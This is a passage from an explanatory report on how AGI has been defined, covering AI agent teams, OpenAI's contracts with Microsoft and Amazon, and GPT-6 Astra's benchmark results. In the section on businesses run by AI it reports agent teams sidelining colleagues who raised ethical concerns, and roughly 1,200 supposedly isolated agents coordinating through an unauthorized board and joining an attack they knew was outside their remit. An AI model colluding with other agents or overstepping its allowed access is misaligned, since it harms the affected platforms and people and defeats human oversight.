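A human project manager would have made many of the same decisions. But the comparison with the earlier 11 days overstates the AI's achievement, because Anthropic supplied 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved and 59 milestones on the way to the theorem. Choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a proof.

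The second run was also cheap for a project of this size. Martin and colleagues report that it used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives Fable 5.2's public price as $40 per million output tokens, so those tokens would cost about $80,000. The total would be higher, since Anthropic also charges for the text a model reads.

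Teams of agents can build software, too. Mediasat reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. More than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system boots on a laptop and has a windowed interface, a login screen and an installer. That is a lot of work from one request, but a company that sells an operating system also has to support it for years.

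If Level 5 only means finishing a project that would otherwise require an organization, AI reached it in 2026 with the Fermat formalization, which mathematicians had expected to take years. Under this definition, it doesn't matter who chose the project or what happens after it ends.

### Teamwork without a proof checker

Formalization suits large teams because they can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct. If 999 agents fail to prove a statement and one succeeds, the team has a proof. Most organizations have no comparable way to check their work, so they have to decide whose judgment to trust.

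Researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of AI agents did worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them which one was the expert, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026). The agents tended to compromise between the expert's opinion and everyone else's, and the problem got worse as teams grew.

An open-ended goal makes coordination harder still. Researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, three hours to build a thriving civilization in the video game Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, after which the colony dropped many of its ambitious plans and survived cautiously. Four agents once took 11 minutes to choose a "sole fertilizer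 operator," whose only job was to spread one piece of bone meal. One game is weak evidence, but the researchers had seen similar behavior in coding agents.

Anthropic's experiments suggest a reason. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request going in and a clear result coming out. They struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The Fermat team mostly avoided that situation because it had a lead and a list of statements, but a company's sales and engineering departments can't avoid it.

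### Businesses run by AI

The best-known attempt to have AI run a business is Project Vend, which Anthropic began in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the products, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts too readily and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

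Those results are now mostly outdated. In a second phase later in 2025, Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools for tracking costs, and added another agent as chief executive. Weeks when the shop lost money became rare.

But customers could still persuade an AI shopkeeper to give away its stock. When The Wall Street Journal tried one in its newsroom, journalists got it to hand over a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory for free, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Few shops have customers this determined to break them, but a business that handles real money online will attract some, and they will have more to gain than the journalists did.

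TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that Xu, Song and colleagues released in December 2024, simulates a software firm and gives an agent 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and human resources. The agent has to use the firm's internal websites and sometimes ask simulated colleagues for information. The best model completed 24% of the tasks at first, and a 2025 model completed about 30%. Both scores are too old to indicate what agents can do in late 2026. The benchmark tests the work of an employee rather than an organization, because the agent doesn't decide what needs doing.

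In a more recent trial, the AI made that decision. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues and wrote a marketing plan. It estimated its chance of success at 20–40%.

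Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in this plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped before the launch because he worried that the business would sell people something poor. He suspects that it could work if a person put in a few hours a week, and he thinks AI probably can't yet run a business independently. The trial is good evidence that a model can plan a business, but it didn't test whether a model can keep one going, because the business never opened.

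An organization that needed a few hours of human work a week would still have a very small staff. In the Y Combinator interview, Tan and Altman discussed companies that would make billions of dollars a year with fewer than 100 employees, perhaps only one. A one-person company could transform the economy without reaching a strict version of Level 5, because that person might make every important decision.

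### Replacing a whole organization

Besides completing tasks, an existing organization decides what to aim for, owns money, signs contracts and has to answer for its mistakes.

People set the goal in every project described above. Mollick's project gave the AI the most freedom because the model picked the business, but he had already decided that it should make money, and how much. A hospital's managers have to choose between shorter waiting lists and a new cancer ward, and no experiment so far has let an AI make such a choice for real patients.

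Researchers have simulated some of these conflicts. Anthropic and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, gave 12 business consulting and software tasks to single agents and to teams of agents with different roles. In every task, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted to raise its profit margins through new loans. According to Infobae, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered that predatory, and suggested financial health programs instead. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team drew up a plan aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

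The researchers blamed the division of labor. An agent whose only job was to calculate projections didn't consider the whole plan, and when agents raised ethical concerns, others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. Human companies fail in the same way, but their employees can resign or call a regulator, and they can be sent to prison. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so better models may reduce the problem.

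Large groups of agents can behave badly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, analyzed a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had made contact through an unauthorized message board. Once they found a way to attack the platform, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active joined in, according to UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams*. Infobae adds that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their remit but thought helping the group would be useful.

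The agents can't be held responsible in any ordinary sense. An AI system generally can't own property, sign a contract in its own name or pay damages, so a person or company has to do these things for it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An AI could therefore do all of an airline's daily work and still need people to take responsibility for it. If Level 5 includes legal responsibility, lawmakers would have to change the law before any model could reach it.

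OpenAI doesn't appear to have set a date for Level 5, and Altman didn't give Tan one. He came closest in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, published in November 2025, when he said that AI could largely run a major division of OpenAI within a small number of years. He also expected that an AI would someday do his job better than he does, and he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI chief executive. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is more definite, but it covers only research, not other work such as fundraising and legal defense.

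## The AGI clauses in OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI could leave Level 5 vague because none of its known contracts depended on reaching that level. From 2019, however, its contracts with Microsoft included an AGI clause, which would reduce Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had built AGI. The companies changed the clause in 2023 and again in 2025, and apparently removed it in April 2026.

### The 2019 license

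Microsoft agreed in July 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got a commercial license to its technology. OpenAI said in its announcement that it needed a lot of money for computing power but didn't want to change its focus by building a product. Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as its preferred partner, and the license would not cover AGI.

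The 36-page contract copies its definition of AGI almost unchanged from OpenAI's charter. But *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* shows that the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system," while the charter says "systems." Read strictly, the singular is more demanding, because one system would have to do most of the work, and a collection of specialized ones wouldn't count. Lawyers might not read it so strictly, since many contracts treat the singular as including the plural.

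OpenAI's board had the power to declare AGI, and it would have applied a vague standard to a decision in which the company had a lot of money at stake.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, seems to have been more interested in another limit on the investment. OpenAI had just set up a "capped-profit" company, which restricted how much investors could earn. In an email that GeekWire found among documents from Musk's lawsuit, Hood wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she doubted it was very constraining. She expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling OpenAI cloud computing on Azure.

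The two limits could have worked together, though. Willison quotes a 2023 scenario by the columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says "bye." The investors are upset but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to those terms.

Microsoft also had a veto over OpenAI's "Major Decisions," including changes to the company's structure, and this proved more useful than any definition of AGI. These decisions needed the approval of OpenAI's limited partners, whose votes depended on how much each had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total.

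### The profit test of 2023

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and that year the companies added a second definition of AGI. The Information revealed it in a December 2024 report, quoted by Willison. Under this definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that the contract calls this "sufficient AGI" and that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to declare it.

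The figure came from the profit cap, not from a theory of intelligence. Most of it was probably Microsoft's share. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed in testimony in May 2026 that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote to the memo showed the return increasing by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). If the contract's definition of AGI followed the cap, it would have become harder to meet every year.

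Profit is a strange measure of intelligence. An ordinary chatbot with enough users might make $100 billion from advertising, and a brilliant model might never make any money because it was too expensive to run. But the definition protected Microsoft, which couldn't lose its rights under this test until OpenAI's technology was valuable enough to pay it back.

The test was whether OpenAI's systems could generate the $100 billion, so someone could have forecast the profits before OpenAI had earned them, and would have had to. OpenAI had just over $20 billion in revenue in 2025. At that rate, even with no costs, it would have needed almost five years to earn $100 billion. But a forecaster could easily have assumed rapid growth, so Microsoft had good reason to insist on approving the result.

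Accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the board's power to declare AGI. The Information's use of "only" suggests that it did. But Fortune (2025) reported that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and GeekWire also described a declaration by OpenAI's board as enough to cut Microsoft off from future models. The accounts are compatible if the profit test defined a second kind of AGI with its own procedure, which fits Wired's report. In that case, the requirement for Microsoft's approval protected Microsoft only if OpenAI chose to rely on the profit test.

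### The bargaining of 2025

Microsoft wanted any declaration of AGI to come late, or at least not from OpenAI alone. It had built Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models. In a 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let a young Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and so needed access to OpenAI's intellectual property.

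OpenAI, by contrast, had an interest in declaring AGI, because doing so would have let it keep its best technology for itself. Even the possibility of a declaration gave it leverage. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

But OpenAI needed Microsoft's cooperation in 2025. In December 2024 it had announced that it would end its capped-profit structure, and it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change, although Microsoft had no votes on OpenAI's board. A SoftBank-led funding round depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* put OpenAI's potential loss at up to $10 billion.

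Each company could therefore hurt the other, but Microsoft's threat was more credible. Microsoft only had to withhold its consent until December 31. OpenAI would have had to convince the public, and probably a judge, that it had built AGI, while relying on Microsoft for much of its computing power.

They also disagreed about what OpenAI was worth, which affected how large a stake Microsoft would get. Morgan Stanley, which advised Microsoft, estimated $122–177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, on OpenAI's side, estimated $353 billion. On September 11 the companies signed a memorandum that gave them 45 days to finalize the terms. Microsoft (2025) publicly described it as non-binding and gave no details. The companies closed the deal on October 28, two days after the deadline.

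Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, worth around $135 billion, with no cap on its returns. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts and let OpenAI develop some products with other companies. The deal allowed OpenAI to restructure, but its board could no longer decide alone whether the company had reached AGI.

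### The expert panel

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The agreement also made AGI less important to Microsoft, whose rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails."

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end sooner, when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models, along with models intended only for internal use. The definition excluded model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running a model, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those.

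Neither company announced who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members, how long they would have to decide or what definition they would apply. The profit test was an awkward candidate because its $100 billion figure came from the cap on Microsoft's returns, which the same deal removed. The companies could have kept the number anyway, which would have required accountants, or told the panel to use the 2019 definition, which would have required economists who know what most jobs involve.

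The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI itself, alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power until AGI was "declared." The provisions on research and revenue instead required the panel to verify AGI. If the difference in wording was deliberate, OpenAI would have freed Microsoft from the limits by declaring AGI, even if the panel later rejected the declaration. That would have given OpenAI a small reason not to declare AGI lightly.

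The Decoder found it ironic that the companies had tied billions of dollars to a concept that both chief executives had played down. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Nadella had dismissed companies that award themselves an AGI milestone in remarks he made in February. The criticism is fair to Altman, because his company kept an important contract term that used the word, but less fair to Nadella, because a panel of outsiders reasonably addresses his complaint.

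### The 2026 amendment

The arrangement lasted six months. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the two companies' agreement hadn't changed. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they again didn't say what the definition was.

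Two months later, on April 27, OpenAI and Microsoft amended the agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell AI products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might violate its Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

In the new announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Microsoft's license to its models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share (20%, according to The Decoder) of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total, which The Information later reported as $38 billion. These payments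 would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress."

Commentators concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was gone. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reasoned that technology progress must include AGI. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, read it the same way, and Willison qualified the same conclusion with "as far as I can tell." The Decoder reported the end of the clause as a fact but cited only OpenAI's announcement. These accounts all rest on the same text, so their agreement provides little additional evidence that the clause is gone.

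Neither company appears to have said outright that the clause has ended. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Microsoft published the same joint text on its own blog.

The inference is very strong for the payments, because if they don't depend on OpenAI's progress, building AGI can't end them. It is also strong for the main license, which has a fixed end date and since October had covered models built after AGI. Exclusivity had been due to last until AGI, but the companies ended it without waiting for that.

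The research rights are less certain. In October the companies had agreed that these would end in 2030 or once the panel verified AGI, but the April announcement covers only models and products. Field wrote that there was no longer a panel, but the companies didn't say whether there was. They may have dropped the research provision, replaced it with a fixed date or left it as it was. The difference could matter, because research includes models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and some of its strongest models, such as those behind its 2026 mathematical results, were unreleased when it announced the results. It is also unclear whether Microsoft still has to observe the limits on computing power.

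Both companies had reason to remove AGI from the payment terms. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have paid indefinitely if it never reached AGI, but Microsoft could have lost the income within a year or two if the panel verified a declaration of AGI. With a cap and a fixed end date, OpenAI knows the most it will owe, and Microsoft's income no longer depends on a panel's decision. This also helps if OpenAI decides to sell shares to the public, since investors would find it hard to price a large payment that depends on the meaning of AGI.

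### A declaration on three dates

To show the effect of these changes, the table compares what would happen if OpenAI announced in January 2025, January 2026 or June 2026 that its newest model is AGI. It assumes that the profit test and the board's power were both in force in 2025, and that the panel would agree with OpenAI in January 2026.

| Declaration | Who decides | What Microsoft loses | What Microsoft keeps |
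|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI's board, under the 2019 definition. Under the profit test, Microsoft has to approve. | Rights to the new model and later ones | Its license to earlier models, its capped share of profits and its veto over a restructuring |
| January 2026 | OpenAI declares AGI, and the expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to research methods | Rights to models and products through 2032, including the new one, its stake of about 27% and OpenAI's Azure commitment |
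| June 2026 | Nobody has to, as far as payments and the main license are concerned | Nothing that the companies have announced | A nonexclusive license through 2032, payments through 2030 up to the cap, and its stake |

Microsoft would have had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI in January 2025. If OpenAI's board had declared o3, previewed the month before, to be AGI, Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4o and o1. But its customers would soon have wanted o3, and OpenAI would have had no obligation to provide it. Willison says the old clause would have made Microsoft's commercial rights "null and void," but the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" supports the milder reading, because o1 would still have predated AGI. The declaration would have been risky for OpenAI too, since Microsoft could have responded by blocking the restructuring that OpenAI had announced in December.

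A year later, Microsoft could have offered the new model to its customers through 2032. It would have lost money, but perhaps not immediately, because the companies had agreed to spread the revenue-share payments over a longer period. If the panel had rejected the declaration, Microsoft would have kept its share of revenue and its rights to research. Its exclusive rights would probably have continued, though the companies wrote only that these lasted "until" AGI and didn't say whether a declaration was enough to end them or the panel had to verify it first.

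By June 2026, declaring AGI would have mattered mainly for publicity. Microsoft might have welcomed a declaration, since it owned a large part of OpenAI and could sell the model. The main exception was Microsoft's access to research, which a declaration could still have affected if the October provision was in force and the panel still existed to apply it.

### How the levels could have mattered

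None of the known versions of the contract mentions OpenAI's five levels, so reaching one had no contractual effect. But the 2019 definition of AGI didn't include a test for whether a system met it. If the companies had gone to court over a declaration of AGI, they would have needed other evidence of what OpenAI's models could do, and they could easily have quoted OpenAI's own statements about its progress.

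On January 23, 2025, Altman called Operator the beginning of a step into Level 3. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI that month, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked how a company just starting on the third of five levels had already built something that outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI's levels don't specify where AGI falls, and the company could have said so in reply. But Operator needed its user for every login and payment, which would have made it a poor candidate for AGI on any version of the scale.

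Clear criteria could also have helped OpenAI. Suppose it had published a set of tasks for Level 5, such as a year of a company's accounting, purchasing and customer service, and outside experts had later confirmed that a model did them all better than the company's staff. Microsoft would then have found it hard to dismiss a declaration of AGI as a bargaining tactic, though it could still have objected that one company's work is not most of the economy.

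Specific levels would have made it easier to defend a well-founded declaration of AGI and harder to defend a premature one. This may be why people at OpenAI reportedly cited the relationship with Microsoft as a reason to hold back the Five Levels paper.

The short public list would have been weaker evidence than the paper, because each side could have quoted whichever wording of a level suited its case. OpenAI also wrote the list five years after it signed the contract, so the list could only show how far OpenAI thought it had come, not what the two companies had meant by AGI in 2019.

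The levels would have been even less relevant to the profit test. A model that can run an organization might be worth $100 billion. But to prove that, OpenAI would have had to estimate how many customers would pay for the model, how much they would pay and how much it would cost to run.

### Amazon's investment

Two days before Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI, The Information reported that part of the money could depend on AGI. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI*, the companies were still negotiating, but under the terms being discussed Amazon would invest $15 billion first. The remaining $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Tom's Hardware described the AGI condition as an "as-yet-undefined" milestone.

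In its announcement, Amazon wrote only that the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met." The company also filed the contract for this second part with the US financial regulator. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) confirms that a public listing would oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares. So would a "Mandatory Funding Event," but Amazon removed the definition from the public version. The visible text doesn't mention AGI.

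Altman seemed to deny a connection. GeekWire quoted him as telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," and took this to mean that Amazon's deal has no AGI clause. But the old Microsoft contract would have ended some of Microsoft's rights when OpenAI reached AGI, while the reported terms would have required Amazon to make a payment. A deal can include such a payment without stopping at AGI, so Altman's statement doesn't rule out the condition that The Information described.

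Under the contract, OpenAI has to notify Amazon within two business days after the event occurs, and Amazon then has five business days to buy the shares. This timetable suits an event with an obvious date, such as signing an agreement or reaching a sales figure. It could also work for a formal declaration that AGI had been reached, but it doesn't suit an argument about whether a model outperforms people at most jobs. The companies may also have dropped the AGI condition in the last two days of negotiation.

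The contract also includes a "Specified Event" that can delay Amazon's purchase. Amazon removed the definition of this term as well, but it is less likely to refer to AGI. The contract provides for the event to end, as a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation might, but once OpenAI had reached AGI, that would hardly change.

SoftBank's 2025 funding depended on a simpler condition: whether OpenAI completed its restructuring by the end of the year, which could be checked from documents. If Amazon's money does depend on AGI, OpenAI would have a strong incentive to declare AGI before the commitment expires on December 31, 2028. The public text doesn't provide for an independent panel like the one Microsoft obtained.

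## OpenAI's changing definitions of AGI, from the 2018 charter to GPT-6 Astra

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI could talk about AGI with little legal risk because its payments to Microsoft apparently no longer depended on it. In September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing," and OpenAI's use of the term has been similarly vague since 2018.

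### From the charter to the levels

The 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work. By 2023 OpenAI was also using a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans," which doesn't mention autonomy or work. The same year, OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit-based definition to their contract. In July 2024, OpenAI shifted from defining AGI to describing five levels of progress toward it.

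In December 2024, Altman said the term "AGI" was becoming less useful as OpenAI got closer to it, because some people meant something like o1 and others meant true superintelligence. He at first offered the five levels as a substitute, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"*. He was still playing down the term in August 2025, and days before the Astra launch he reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term," according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

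The same machine could count as AGI under some of these definitions but not others. For example, a model might answer research questions better than specialists in every academic field and do most office tasks better than the professionals paid to do them. But it might also need someone to give it each task, stop for approval before spending money, and be unable to control a robot.

This model isn't AGI under the charter, because it isn't highly autonomous. It might also fail the charter's requirement to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, depending on how much of that work is done at a desk. It almost certainly is AGI under the 2023 phrase, since having its tasks assigned doesn't make it less smart. It could meet the profit test too, if enough companies subscribed. On the five levels, it is well past Level 2 and meets the loosest wordings of Levels 3 and 4, but it doesn't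 reach Level 5. The scale doesn't specify which level counts as AGI.

The charter's definition can also be the looser of the two. Suppose a company sells thousands of cheap programs and robots, each of which does one routine job without supervision, slightly better than a person. Together they could outperform people at most valuable work, and this could satisfy the charter because it refers to "systems" in the plural. But none of them would be generally smarter than a person, as the other definition requires.

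### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman's most cautious statement about AGI at the press briefing was that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." He also predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to Astra. His strongest statement, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, was "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

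When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). His answer supports the view that the AGI clause with Microsoft is gone, but describing AGI this way makes his claim impossible to check. The charter's definition is vague, but it at least specifies whom AGI must outperform and at what.

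Siegler concluded that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term, which is what Altman had just called it. This may be partly right, but Brockman may also have been sincere. Before Astra, he had told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was settled: "it is going to go to AGI."

No one at OpenAI seems to have used the five levels to support the claim. Altman had linked both o1 and Operator to a level, but OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions neither the levels nor AGI, and Brockman's reported remarks don't mention the levels either. Citing them would have been awkward, since nobody at OpenAI had publicly claimed even Level 4.

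Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, took a different tone in an essay that OpenAI published around the launch. He expected further jumps in capability, at least as large, within a few years and called for "extreme caution." According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, he said OpenAI's priorities were an AI researcher, then scientific progress, and then a personal AGI for everyone. This doesn't strictly contradict Brockman, since a company could build AGI years before everyone has one, but it places at least that kind of AGI in the future.

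### Astra's results and the charter

The launch page results most relevant to a claim of AGI under the charter are those on ordinary work. Astra scored 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multistep workflows, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

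OpenAI didn't list human scores next to these figures, so they don't directly show whether Astra outperforms people. Still, someone who failed at more than half of the workflows in their job probably wouldn't keep it. Epoch AI's trial of the later GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work also suggests that the model falls short of human workers. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* concluded that Astra moved further toward the autonomy that the charter requires than any earlier OpenAI model.

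Astra also didn't lead on every broad measure. OpenAI's own table lists it at 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, compared with 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. An index may not reflect an important advance, but anyone who calls Astra AGI based on this one would have to say the same of Claude Fable 5.1.

The case for a jump is much stronger in mathematics. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult problems, and OpenAI released two new results on prime numbers with it. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called the launch the "end of one era, start of another," in a comment that OpenAI printed in the section on science.

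Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further than Burnham and declared that AGI had arrived. But he had already said so in March, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia makes the 100,000 Blackwell chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Tom's Hardware concluded that Astra was an improved coding model and "isn't AGI." The Hornet, a business newsletter, says AI has reached human level in reasoning but has a long way to go in acting in the world. By that assessment, Astra comes much closer to fitting the 2023 phrase than the charter's definition.

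### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The result most often cited in support of Brockman was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a model gets little help from what it has read.

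The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the designers recorded how many actions human testers took and used the median among those who finished it. If that median is h and the AI needs a actions, its score for the level is:

score = (h / a)²

The foundation caps this score slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and unfinished levels count as zero. An AI that tries every possibility may eventually win a game but will score close to zero.

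Astra scored 99.9% in one run and 62.7% in another on the same 55 games, which ARC Prize keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two runs used different harnesses, the software that sends each picture to the model and each move back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to summarize the history when it gets too long.

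OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Changing the two settings raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

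OpenAI's version seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because no human tester had to forget their plan after each move. It also didn't need more computing. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,100. But the standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that.

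The memory settings mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none." TNW also corrected its launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% even though Sol's score came from the standard harness.

That headline is overstated, because the model clearly mattered too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning on the public games, which are easier than the private ones on which Astra scored 99.9%.

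Another model may have matched the score, which is a more serious problem for treating it as a sign of AGI. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, up from 30.16%. The company ran this test itself, and if it used the public games, the result is less impressive than Astra's.

### Where the human score of 48% comes from

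TechRepublic compared Astra's 99.9% with 48% for an average human tester. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games. Both human figures can be right, because the first is an average tester's score and the second is the share of games that humans are able to solve.

The 48% is OpenAI's estimate from its July post, based on ARC Prize's records of human play. OpenAI published it beside Sol's scores on the public games. Since the private games are harder for people too, the average person would probably score below 48% on the games Astra played.

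The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, though most attempts failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games that add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one of the games, but only two of 12 finished another. An average score near 48% is plausible given these results, because players earned partial credit for levels they finished before getting stuck.

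The testers were members of the public who came to a center in San Francisco for 90 minutes and got one attempt at each game. They received a fixed payment and only $5 more for each game they solved, so some may have given up early. An average that includes them is a poor measure of what people can do.

ARC Prize's own comparison is more demanding because its baseline for each level includes only people who finished that level. Even so, Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median person in that baseline on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as people, an ability that ARC Prize had expected to keep separating people from AI.

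ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI." The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and its games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. That warning is consistent with what it wrote when it released its human data: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Failing to learn a simple game shows that a system lacks an ability people have, but learning the game doesn't prove that it has every other ability people have.

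### The perplexity proposal

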